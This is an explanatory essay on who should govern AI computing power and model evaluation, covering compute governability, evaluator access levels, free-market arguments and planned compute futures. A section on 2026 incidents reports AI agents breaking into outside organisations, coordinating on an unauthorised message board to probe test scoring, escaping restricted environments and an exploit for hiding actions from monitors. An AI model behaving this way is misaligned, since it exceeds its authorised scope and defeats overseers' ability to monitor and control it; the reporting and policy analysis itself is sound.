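# Markets or the state: who should govern access to AI computing power and model evaluation

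## Computing power, model evaluation and who can govern them

AI governance covers the laws, institutions and customs that influence which AI systems companies build and how people use them. Outsiders can exert this influence mainly through computing power and model evaluation. Computing power, or compute, means the chips, and the time on those chips, that developers need to train and run AI models. Model evaluation means testing what a model can do, how it behaves and whether its safeguards hold. Some people would leave control of both to private contracts and ordinary law, others would have the state ration the chips and run the tests, and many proposals lie in between. The dispute mostly concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models of their time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

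### Training a model and running it

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a computer multiplies and adds to turn an input into an output. To train a language model, a developer feeds in text, measures how badly the model predicts the next word, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats this over trillions of words. Running the finished model, called inference, computes outputs without changing the weights.

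Engineers measure training and inference in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text, and inference takes two operations per weight for every token of output. For a model with 500 billion weights and a training text of 30 trillion tokens, training takes 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13), or 9 × 10^25 FLOP. An answer of a thousand tokens takes about 10^15 FLOP, so about 90 billion answers use as much compute as training. OpenAI has around a billion users, so this is about 90 answers per user.

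This is why running models takes up so many of the world's chips. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) estimated that most AI compute already went to inference. Frontier developers divide theirs more evenly. Epoch AI, a research institute, reports in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly in half between inference and research and development. Much of the research half goes to experiments. Epoch AI compared OpenAI with two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, and found that the final training run took only a small share of each company's research and development spending on compute. Since 2024 developers have also sold "reasoning" models, which use extra compute when they answer. A regulator who watches only final training runs will therefore miss most of what a developer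 does with its chips.

Customers usually rent compute by the GPU-hour, which is one hour's use of one AI chip. Nvidia's H100, which analysts use as a yardstick, performs at most about 2 × 10^15 operations a second in the low-precision arithmetic common in training. If a developer gets 40% of that in practice, the training run above takes about 32 million GPU-hours, or a little over two months on 20,000 chips.

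### Why compute is governable

AI depends on data, algorithms and skilled people as well as chips. Sastry and colleagues gave what has become the standard argument for focusing on computing power. It is detectable, excludable (its owner can keep others from using it) and quantifiable, and its supply chain is very concentrated. None of the other inputs does well on all four criteria. Anyone can copy a published algorithm for free, and there is no good unit for measuring talent. A finished model is even harder to track, because its weights are a file, and a thief who copies the file may need only a few dozen chips to run it. Sastry and colleagues conclude that rules on how people use AI will not be enough for the gravest risks, and that governments will also need some control over its development. However, they disagree among themselves about which of the policies they describe, if any, would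 be desirable.

Evidence since 2024 allows a rough check on each property. The buildings are fairly easy to detect. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts even before cooling, and equipment on that scale is hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre database describes how analysts search commercial satellite images for rows of cooling fans, backup generators and a substation, then estimate the power draw from the number and size of the fans. They check the result against building permits and company statements. They estimate that the database covered 46% of the world's deployed AI compute as of 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. That is a large share for a private group with no legal powers, although most of the sites are in the United States. The analysts often can't find out who rents the chips inside, because the contracts tend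 to be secret. To learn that, a government would have to make the owners report it.

How excludable chips are depends on who is doing the excluding. Two customers cannot use the same chip for different work at the same moment, and whoever has the chip can disconnect a user. A cloud company can do this to a tenant in minutes. Keeping chips out of another country is much harder for a government, because it depends on every buyer and reseller down the line. The United States has barred sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about 3% of the world's stock and roughly a third of China's. Even the low end of the estimated range (290,000 to 1.6 million) is a serious leak. The range is wide mostly because nobody knows what fraction of smuggling is detected.

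Quantifiability is the least controversial of the four. Chips have published specifications, so an analyst can multiply the number of chips by their speed and express any fleet in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's fleet at 1.74 million in December 2025. Its estimate for Google DeepMind ranges from about 1.0 to 2.5 million because outsiders cannot see how Google divides its chips among its businesses. But counting the operations used to train a model does not directly measure how capable or dangerous the model is. Sastry and colleagues call training compute only a high-level proxy for this.

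One Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures about 90% of those chips. Chip design has become slightly less concentrated since 2024, when Nvidia held over 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs. By the end of 2025, Google owned more AI compute than anyone else, which Epoch AI attributes to chips Google designed itself.

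Control over computing power could become less effective. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls the assumption that frontier training happens in identifiable data centres "increasingly fragile", since a developer can spread a run over many sites, or split it among several cloud companies so that no single piece looks large. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given capability. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI, cites an estimate that this requirement halves every eight months. If that trend continues, controlling compute will quickly become less useful for restricting any fixed level of capability, though it will still work for the most capable models as long as developers need enormous clusters to build them.

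### What an evaluator gets to see

In a typical evaluation of dangerous capabilities, testers give a model tasks such as planning a cyberattack or troubleshooting work with a pathogen, and score the results. Testers can miss a capability the model has (a false negative) or overrate the model (a false positive). How often they err depends heavily on evaluation access, which is what the developer lets them see and use.

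At the lowest level, which researchers call black-box access, testers can only send inputs and read outputs, as any customer would, though ideally before release. The weakness of this approach is that testers cannot tell from a refusal whether the model is unable to do the task or its safety training stopped it.

Developers can resolve this by giving testers a version with the safeguards removed. They can supply a "helpful-only" model, which has not gone through the training that teaches refusal, and switch off the filters that screen inputs and outputs. Testers then see more closely what the model can do. Sources classify this access differently. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count it as black-box access because the testers still only send inputs and read outputs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026)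 puts helpful-only models under "outside-the-box" access, along with company documents. A company's report that outsiders had black-box access therefore doesn't by itself show whether they tested a model with or without its safeguards.

With grey-box access, testers see part of the model's workings, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next token, or they may retrain the model on their own data. White-box access extends to the weights and everything computed from them. Suppose a model gives a certain harmful reply once in 10,000 tries. A tester who samples 1,000 replies has a chance of 1 − (0.9999)^1000, or about 10%, of seeing it. A tester who can read the token probabilities can calculate the odds of that reply without waiting for it to appear. But those probabilities can also help someone reconstruct details of the model's design, and a leak of the weights would give away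 the whole model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) describes a compromise, "de facto white-box" access, in which testers run any analysis they like on the developer's machines but cannot copy the weights.

The last level covers training data, logs, internal test results and the staff who can explain them. An outsider with this access can check the company's claims, but companies often disclose little. OpenAI once attested to METR, a non-profit evaluator, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. This was better than no disclosure, but far less informative than letting METR read the results.

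Evaluators also need enough time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found that outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, which was enough to find obvious problems but seldom enough to design a new test. The code also calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term, and *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that developers still decide what access outsiders get.

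### Why the two belong together

Whoever controls compute has a say in who can build a frontier model, and whoever controls evaluation has a say in what everyone else knows about it. Either kind of control is weak alone. A regulator may learn that a company has spent 10^26 FLOP on a training run without knowing whether the model can help an amateur make a weapon. An evaluator may have excellent tests but no model to try them on, because the developer refuses access or because nobody has heard of the model yet. Compute records show evaluators where to look for models, and the power to withhold chips gives developers a reason to allow testing.

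Governments have already linked computing power to model evaluation. A 2023 US executive order, since repealed, required developers to tell the government about training runs above a set size and share the results of their safety tests. The EU's AI Act also uses training compute to decide which developers face the strictest reporting duties, which include reporting test results.

### From minimal intervention to public ownership

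The possible regimes can be roughly ordered by how much the state does, from least to most. The examples below are simplified.

| Regime | Who holds the controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal intervention | Chip owners, developers and customers, under general law | A developer rents chips, tests its own model and faces a lawsuit if the model injures someone. |
| Market mechanisms | The same parties, steered by prices and premiums | An insurer charges a developer less if its model passes an outside test. |
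| Tradable permits | Developers, under a total that a regulator fixes | A regulator caps training compute for the year, and developers buy and sell shares of the cap. |
| Regulatory market | Competing private overseers, whom the government licenses | A developer chooses among licensed evaluators, and an evaluator that misses serious dangers loses its licence. |
| Licensing | A public agency that can refuse | A developer may not begin a very large training run until the agency approves its safety plan. |
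| Public ownership | The state itself | A government owns the chips, and its own laboratory decides which projects may use them. |

No country takes a single position between market and state control. In the United States, private companies own most of the chips and rent them out at market prices, while the federal government restricts exports and supports a public computing resource for researchers. The European Union subsidises chip factories and funds public supercomputers, yet its AI Act leaves much of the testing to developers and the evaluators they choose. A country can also treat chips and testing differently, for example by letting anyone buy chips but requiring official tests.

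Leaving governance to markets still involves the state. A contract for a million GPU-hours is worth signing because a court will enforce it, and a cloud company can keep intruders off its machines partly because hacking is a crime. Epoch AI points out that selling smuggled chips is not illegal inside China, though American export law makes the same sale to the same buyer an offence. A busy resale market has grown up in China, where reporters counted more than 70 distributors in 2024. Supporters of minimal intervention take for granted the law of contract, fraud and tort (the law of compensation for harm), but object to rules and agencies specific to AI development.

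### Four terms from economics

Arguments over these regimes rely on a few ideas from economics. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and so isn't reflected in its price. When a bar hires a band, the price of the drinks doesn't account for the neighbours' lost sleep. Information asymmetry exists when one party knows more than another about a product's quality or risk. For example, the seller of a used car knows more about its gearbox than the buyer does.

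Regulatory capture occurs when rules or agencies are steered toward the interests of an organised group. Taxi owners, for example, may persuade a city to stop issuing taxi licences because each owner gains a good deal, while each passenger loses too little to attend the hearing. The knowledge problem is the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that a central authority cannot gather the dispersed knowledge reflected in prices. When frost ruins part of the orange crop, juice becomes more expensive and millions of households buy less, though hardly any of them know about the frost.

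## The case for minimal intervention

People who would regulate AI companies only through general law mostly argue that nobody yet knows which special rules would help, and that even if somebody did, officials would have poor incentives to choose them. Few claim that AI is harmless.

Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, argues mainly against public ownership. His *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes both "hard" nationalisation, where the government owns AI companies outright, and a "soft" version where it takes shares or a cut of the profits. By June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders had called for the public to own half of each large AI company, and Trump administration officials had reportedly discussed acquiring shares in companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Thierer, like Hayek,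 sees a market as a process of discovery in which firms try rival designs and business models, and competition shows which ones work. Once the government co-owns the firms, officials have to decide which of them deserve support and which technical approaches to develop.

This argument is stronger against hard nationalisation than against soft nationalisation. A government could hold shares as a pension fund does and leave the engineering to managers, though ministers might struggle to avoid interfering in a company whose losses voters blamed on them. The argument also doesn't apply to many AI rules, because a company that must publish its safety tests can still build whatever model it likes. Thierer would accept broad-based taxes or "generally applicable regulations" to deal with the risks.

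### Learning from experience first

John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, objects more broadly to any rules that officials write before a technology has shown what harm it does. In his essay "AI, Society, and Democracy: Just Relax," published in the Stanford collection *The Digitalist Papers* (2024), he argues that nobody has ever foreseen the social effects of a major invention, and that scholars still can't agree whether the industrial revolution helped or hindered democracy. The economist Daron Acemoglu had concluded from the same uncertainty that society should not leave the outcome to entrepreneurs. Cochrane replies that if the consequences are unforeseeable, regulators can't manage them either. The Volokh Conspiracy reprinted this passage in *AI, Society, and Democracy*.

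Cochrane's favourite example is aviation. In an extract that the blogger chandsooran quotes in *Cochrane's Law*, he asks whether a safety regulator in 1910 could have written the rule book for the Boeing 737 without killing air travel. Engineers and officials learned from decades of flying what to require. He also blames vague, excessive fears for holding back nuclear power, which he says made climate change worse, and for bans on genetically modified crops, including a rice with added vitamin A that protects children's sight.

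In a 2026 podcast, the Cato Institute's *AI Must We Act Now*, Cochrane said that before he would accept a rule, its supporters should document a market failure, show that the rule would fix it, and consider how the regulator might fail. He was especially worried about proposals for an agency that approves models before release, as the Food and Drug Administration does with drugs. Because a chatbot is a means of communication, he expected the agency's staff to begin by asking it political questions, such as who won the 2020 election. He also suspected that companies that had sunk hundreds of billions of dollars into models and data centres wanted rules partly to keep competitors out.

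The worry about censorship is a good reason to keep officials away from a model's opinions. It is a much weaker objection to testing whether the model can break into a computer network, as long as the law limits the agency to tests of that kind. Cochrane also argues from past deregulation, saying that warnings about safety proved wrong when the United States deregulated airlines, telephones and trucking. But the airline case is much better evidence against price controls than against safety tests, because Congress ended federal control of fares and routes while the Federal Aviation Administration went on certifying aircraft.

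The aviation industry could learn from its accidents because each one killed a limited number of people and left wreckage to examine. Waiting for experience makes sense for AI if its early failures are also small enough to survive and visible enough to study. Many will be, but people who fear that AI could kill everyone think at least one might not be, and they consider that possibility decisive. Cochrane does not share this fear, and ranks the "vague dangers of AI" below war, pandemics and civil unrest.

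Governments that wait to regulate also need to prepare. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, agree that governments should avoid overregulation for now, but want them to build the capacity to regulate competently if the need becomes clear. Without that capacity, a government may have no staff who understand the technology after a disaster.

Cochrane adds that America can slow AI at home but not in China. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this kind of reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country becomes secure by dismantling safety oversight to win a race. He accepts that AI raises real national security problems but thinks they require stronger rules.

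### Tabarrok's argument against governments

Maxwell Tabarrok starts from premises much closer to those of people who want regulation. In *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024), posted on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, he accepts that people may use AI in dangerous ways (misuse), that AI systems may act against human interests on their own (misalignment), and that competition may push companies to move too fast. But he denies that government involvement would help. He argues that governments consist of thousands of people who each pursue their own welfare under loose constraints, so we should predict what they will do with AI by looking at their incentives.

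One distortion Tabarrok names is omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more severely than equal harm allowed by doing nothing. An official can expect a hearing for approving a dangerous product, but not for delaying a medicine by five years. Tabarrok mentions this bias only briefly, as a reason to expect costly rules on misuse along with some sensible ones. If he is right, regulators will be too cautious. The public would lose some of AI's benefits, but catastrophe would not become more likely, and someone who mainly fears extinction might accept that loss.

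His next premise is that politicians have short horizons. Almost all the costs of a global catastrophe would fall outside any one country's borders and after the next election, so Tabarrok expects governments to ignore them, as he thinks they do with public debt and climate change. They spend billions subsidising fossil fuels and neglect remedies such as a carbon tax. One counterexample is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which governments phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, even though most of the benefit would go to foreigners and future generations. The premise also assumes that the danger is distant, but many people who worry about AI expect the critical period within years, when today's voters and their children will be alive. Seth Herd, who commented on the post, added that few officials had yet heard the argument for existential risk in any detail, and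 that those who understood it might change their attitude.

Tabarrok puts most weight on military competition. He expects governments to regulate private AI while they continue building it into weapons, policing and propaganda, much as states restricted civilian nuclear power while racing each other to build bombs. Government control would then slow AI overall but cause "a relative speed up of the most dystopian uses". A relative speed-up does not mean that military AI would develop faster than it would without regulation. Armies would probably want autonomous weapons with or without civilian safety rules, a point another commenter, quetzal_rainbow, made by asking how a lack of regulation would stop governments from working on AI. Military AI may even slow down if the rules slow the companies that supply the army. Tabarrok's argument is a good reason to doubt that civilian rules would remove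 the military danger, but a much weaker reason to think they would increase it. The case is different if the state takes over the laboratories, because it can then decide which uses come first.

Finally, Tabarrok argues that even successful advocates lose control of what they start. At a Senate hearing in 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted a warning by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs. Tabarrok's larger example is the National Environmental Policy Act, which environmentalists won around 1970 and which makes federal agencies study the effects of projects before approving them. He says it now obstructs solar and wind farms while oil and gas have exemptions, and he expects the same to happen with permits for AI models. But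 he also says this law restricts the federal government more than anyone else. If so, campaigners once pushed through a major law against the government's own incentives, which counts against the claim that those incentives determine what governments do.

### The replies, and whether firms would do better

In the most popular reply, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo said that supporters of regulation already know it often misfires or comes under the industry's control. They want to try anyway because they think a world that doesn't regulate artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) would be even worse. He asked what Tabarrok thought would happen without rules. The Irish Times' *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026) similarly argues that governments should certainly try to regulate AI, though they will probably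 fail.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo distrusted this form of argument. He replied that if you think the world is doomed, your best hope is that you are mistaken, and in that case you don't want to have taken drastic steps. He thought the rules that the most pessimistic people consider sufficient had a significant chance of causing a catastrophe themselves, either by leading to totalitarian government or because governments would be worse than companies at making AI safe. Kokotajlo compared regulation to surgery on a patient who will probably die without it. He did not want every kind of regulation, but at a minimum he wanted companies to tell the public what their internal systems can do, so that nobody could build AGI in secret, and to publish their reasons for thinking those systems safe. He shared the worry about capture, and had left OpenAI partly because he feared that the rules favoured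 at the time would spare the largest companies.

Part of this disagreement is about numbers. Matthew Barnett, another commenter, pointed out that about 0.7% of people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent all those deaths, a one-year pause would mean about 56 million more deaths in a population of 8 billion. For someone who counts only people now alive, the pause would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points. The true threshold is probably lower, because AI is unlikely to prevent every death in its first year, and it is lower still if future generations count. Kokotajlo guessed that a pause around the arrival of AGI would improve the odds of a good outcome by at least ten percentage points. Barnett doubted that any policy could achieve that much, because he put the whole risk at not much more than 10%. But he found it plausible that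 a pause would reduce the risk by more than 0.7 points, and his doubts were mostly about how the extra year would make AI safer.

The commenter cousin_it asked why, if governments care only about their own borders and terms of office, anyone should entrust existential risk to firms that care about next quarter's profit. Tabarrok answered that firms are better at taking account of the future, because the price of an asset reflects what it will earn later. Even a farmer about to retire won't exhaust his soil, because that would lower the price of his farm, whereas a politician about to leave office has no such asset to sell. Cousin_it replied that this argument proves too much, because democracy would be pointless if representatives followed only their own interest.

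The farmer looks after his soil because he would bear the loss himself and because a buyer can inspect the land. A developer's share price reflects the harm its shareholders expect to suffer, but not most of the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else. So asset prices may well make a company patient without making it careful with other people's safety. Tabarrok admitted in the same reply that firms' incentives are "very misaligned in important ways". He thinks the question is whether we can rely on government to improve them.

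Tabarrok's question is sensible, but his argument does not show that the answer is no. Evidence that governments are poor stewards would favour unregulated firms only if we also knew that the firms were better, or that rules make them worse. Regulation also usually constrains a company's decisions rather than replacing its judgement with an official's, and some constraints give officials far less power to abuse than others. Officials who decide who may train a model can shut out newcomers or favour a military programme, whereas a duty to publish test results gives them much less scope to do either. Tabarrok's evidence therefore counts heavily against public ownership, somewhat less against licensing, and very little against Kokotajlo's minimal proposal.

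### What general law leaves in place

Even without AI-specific rules, American criminal and civil law applies to AI as it does to any other technology, as Abbott (2024) points out in *Should the Federal Government Regulate Artificial Intelligence?* His examples include a Justice Department investigation of landlords who allegedly used AI software to fix rents.

Contracts can provide some of this governance. A hospital that buys access to a model can require outside test results, and a cloud company can write safety conditions into its rental terms and cut off customers who break them. But a contract binds only the parties who sign it. If an AI agent breaks into someone's computers, the victim has usually signed no such contract and has to rely on tort law, which applies only after the harm and helps only if the defendant can pay.

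Reputation gives companies a reason to be careful before anyone sues. It works well for faults that customers notice, such as a chatbot that invents legal cases, but badly for a near miss inside a laboratory, which customers will hear about only if the company or a victim tells them. Voluntary commitments can narrow this gap, because outsiders can hold a company to a standard it has announced. Fifteen American companies made commitments to the Biden administration in 2023, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) reports that Apple joined them. General law gives such promises some force, since the Federal Trade Commission can sue a company that deceives consumers about its own practices, but the company can avoid this by withdrawing the promise before breaking it.

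General law can also hinder restraint by AI developers. Under antitrust law, an agreement among competitors to hold back is suspect, whatever their motive. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm briefing, notes that plaintiffs have already sued AI developers for allegedly coordinating to "pace" development. Developers who wanted to slow down together might need a special exemption, which would itself be an AI-specific rule.

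### Self-restraint in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A critic of voluntary commitments would predict this, because a company that stops alone gives its rivals time to catch up. Yet Anthropic also held back its Claude Mythos model that spring, warning that it was too powerful for immediate public release. No public accident had forced the decision. Cochrane would note that talk of very powerful AI also helps a company attract investors.

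The most serious known accident of the year happened in July, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) and they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked. A developer cannot restrain a system without knowing what it is doing, and OpenAI's own technical report says the company did not find out that its agents had probably been responsible until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach.

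OpenAI then paused frontier training and moved resources to safety, Heath (2026) reported on 18 August in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. The pause covered two weeks of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models it was preparing for release, and OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests that went back to April. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it said it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

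In September another OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and the company again stopped training its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October. During the pause OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its restricted environments, and they succeeded by exploiting previously unknown software flaws. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by late October the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, had meanwhile found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said that it had patched every flaw affecting its production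 safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. This decision is harder to classify than the pauses. OpenAI's own tests found the problem before it could harm any customer, which is how self-restraint should work. But the news came about a week after the September escape, when OpenAI was under intense public scrutiny, and nobody can say whether the company would have made the same choice without that scrutiny.

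That leaves Mythos as the clearest case of restraint without an accident, and the Astra decision as a possible second. Every training pause followed a breach or an escape. The companies did stop quickly. OpenAI's September pause began about the same day as the escape, and few agencies could have ordered one so fast. But the companies alone decided when it was safe to resume. The year 2026 was also not a pure trial of minimal intervention. Crowell & Moring describe a wave of state laws on transparency and incident reporting, a safety-audit requirement in Illinois and a bill before Congress. The prospect of regulation gives companies a reason to behave well, which they would lose if the threat went away.

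### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which a later White House statement lists as SpaceX. Trump called the approach "self-policing". Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president preferred working with AI companies to regulating them.

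According to Crowell & Moring, each company agreed to four layers of oversight. It would run internal controls during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical dangers and attempts by a model to gain unintended access to other systems. An internal team and an independent external auditor would each check that the controls worked, and an independent board committee would receive reports from both. The signatories would also meet regularly to set standards, another activity antitrust lawyers may question. The text says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn these steps into law, though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Washington was already considering it.

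The Accord is a doubtful example of companies restraining themselves unprompted. It came eleven weeks after the Hugging Face breach, amid growing calls for legislation, and the president hosted the signing. It still goes further than a general promise to be careful, because an auditor and a board committee could find problems that managers would rather ignore. The value of these checks depends on what the auditor may inspect and whether anyone outside the company reads the results.

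CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies that signed the accord agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the month. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then. The government now has a task force that meets the companies and sets dates with them. This is more than minimal intervention strictly allows, but a company that misses a date will not have broken any law written for AI.

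## The case for markets in computing power

People want more AI chips than exist, so some have to go without. Supporters of compute markets would rather let buyers bid for chips than have a ministry choose worthy projects or chip owners favour their friends. Some supporters only want to improve the existing market by making its prices public. Others want the state to issue a limited number of tradable permits for large training runs, so that prices also reflect the danger of those runs.

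### How companies rent compute

A customer can rent chips from a large cloud company such as Amazon, from a "neocloud" (a newer company that mainly rents out AI chips), on an online marketplace, or from an aggregator that resells other companies' capacity. The research firm SemiAnalysis collects prices from all of these for its rental index, and its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes how widely the quotes are scattered. The terms vary too. On-demand customers pay by the hour and can stop at any time. Spot customers usually pay less, but the owner can take the chips back at short notice. Other customers reserve chips for months or years.

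GPU rents can change quickly. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, renting an H100 on a one-year contract cost $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 by March 2026. At those rates, the cost of a training run of 32 million GPU-hours would have risen from $54 million to $75 million.

When the price of computing power rises, developers drop their least promising experiments. Companies whose jobs can wait run them when chips are cheap, as BCG's *Understanding the new economics of AI compute markets* recommends. Owners of idle chips rent them out, and investors build more data centres. This is Hayek's argument about dispersed knowledge applied to chips. Having to pay gives developers a reason not to ask for more chips than they can use. An official who handed out chips for free would have to ask each developer how many it needed, and every developer would have a reason to exaggerate.

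The market did this job imperfectly in early 2026. SemiAnalysis found that on-demand capacity had sold out for every type of chip, and that customers who had capacity would not give it up despite the higher prices. In a textbook market, the price would have kept rising until some of them did. It was reasonable for customers to keep chips they doubted they could get back, but this left newcomers with almost nothing to rent.

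Two customers can also pay very different rates for the same chip. Carmen Li, who runs the price-data company Silicon Data, complains of "wildly different prices" in an announcement by CME Group (2026), which operates some of the largest American futures exchanges. Li sells benchmarks that would help with this problem, so she has an interest in making it sound serious. But the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates those exchanges, has reached a similar preliminary view. Its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) describes a fragmented market in which companies mostly agree prices in private, and rates vary dramatically by provider, region and type of contract.

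Some of this variation is justified. A thousand chips wired together in one building are worth more to someone training a model than a thousand scattered ones, and a customer who commits for three years can expect a discount. The rest probably comes from ignorance and unequal bargaining power, which are worst for small customers who have seen few other contracts.

### CME's planned futures

A futures contract sets a price today for something to be bought or sold at a later date. In August 2026, CME Group announced futures on the rent of two Nvidia chips, the H100 and the newer B200. Its *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026) sets out the terms. Each contract covers 730 GPU-hours. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) explains that this is one chip running non-stop for an average month (365 ÷ 12 × 24). The contracts are cash-settled, so nobody delivers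 any computing. When a contract expires, one side pays the other the difference between the agreed price and Silicon Data's index of rents, at $7.30 for every cent of difference.

Suppose a start-up will need 100 H100s for a month next spring, and buys 100 futures contracts at $2.40 an hour. If the index and the start-up's own rent both reach $3.00, it pays $219,000 to rent the chips but collects $43,800 on the futures. Its net cost is $175,200, which is what it would have paid at $2.40. If both fall to $2.00 instead, it loses on the futures what it saves on rent, and the net cost is the same.

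A data-centre owner can do the reverse to protect its income, and a bank that accepts chips as collateral gets a public estimate of what they can earn. The Trump administration wants such a market partly to help small customers. Its 2025 AI Action Plan recommended improving the financial market for compute so that start-ups and academics could access large amounts of it. The CFTC's chairman, Michael Selig, went further, saying that "America cannot win the AI race without a robust derivatives market for compute" (PYMNTS, *CFTC Prepares to Draft Rules for Trading Compute Derivatives Contracts*, 2026).

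Cash-settled futures help small customers less than this suggests, because they pay out money and don't supply chips. In a shortage like that of early 2026, the start-up in the example could afford the higher rent but might find no chips to rent.

The index can also differ from what a particular company pays or earns. Some index-makers adjust private rental prices for location and configuration and then average them. Transformer's *Will bets on price of compute help or harm AI economy* gives the example of a data centre whose own prices fall while the index rises, so its hedge pays out little just when it needs the money. All commodity futures carry some of this risk, which traders call basis risk, but it grows as rents vary more between customers.

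### Pricing something nobody can store

Traders normally work out the price of a future from the cost of storage. Suppose oil costs $80 a barrel today, and interest and tank rental for keeping a barrel for a year come to $6. If oil for delivery in a year trades at $95, a trader can buy a barrel now, store it, sell it forward and make $9 without risk. Other traders will do the same until the gap closes, which ties the future price to today's price.

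Computing power can't be stored. If a chip sits idle on Tuesday, its owner can't sell those hours later. The price of a contract for computing power next March therefore depends on the rents traders expect in March and what they charge for bearing the risk. Today's rent puts no firm limit on that price.

The CFTC points to electricity as an earlier case. Grids can't store much power either, yet electricity futures have traded for decades. But compute lacks the daily auctions that many regional power markets run, whose published prices give futures traders a reliable number to settle against.

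Unlike electricity, chips also become obsolete. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) notes that a new generation arrives every 18 to 24 months, so the chip behind a one-year contract may be out of date when the contract expires. CME planned to list contracts 36 months ahead. Under its original schedule, the last contract would have set a September 2029 rental price for a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. *A Defaultable-Commodity Framework for Compute Capacity Contracts* (2026) adds that a company selling compute in advance may fail before it supplies any. A cash-settled contract through a clearing house avoids most of this risk, but a buyer who pays a neocloud for next year's capacity still bears it.

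### Manipulation and the delay

American law lets exchanges list only contracts that are not easy to manipulate. The CFTC asked how anyone would stop a supplier from moving the index by changing its advertised rate, by steering chips towards or away from a marketplace whose trades count towards the index, or by refusing to trade while the index-maker was recording prices.

Traders could be tempted to manipulate the index. A trader who holds 10,000 of CME's contracts gains $730,000 if the index rises by ten cents, while renting 500 chips for three days at 50 cents above the going rate costs an extra $18,000. Those rentals might be enough to move the index in a thin market, though nobody would notice them in a deep one. An exchange can reduce the reward for manipulation by limiting how many contracts each trader holds.

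Andrawes Bahou, who runs the company Compute Desk, warned the CFTC that traders would probably manipulate indexes based on on-demand and short-term rentals. But Bahou has a commercial interest, because Compute Desk makes a rival index and in September announced competing futures with another exchange, Nodal. Tomasz Piskorski, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, said connected companies could also trade with one another to create a false impression of demand. CME's side has a conflict of interest too, because the trading firm DRW backs Silicon Data, which compiles the index, and plans to trade the contracts that settle against it.

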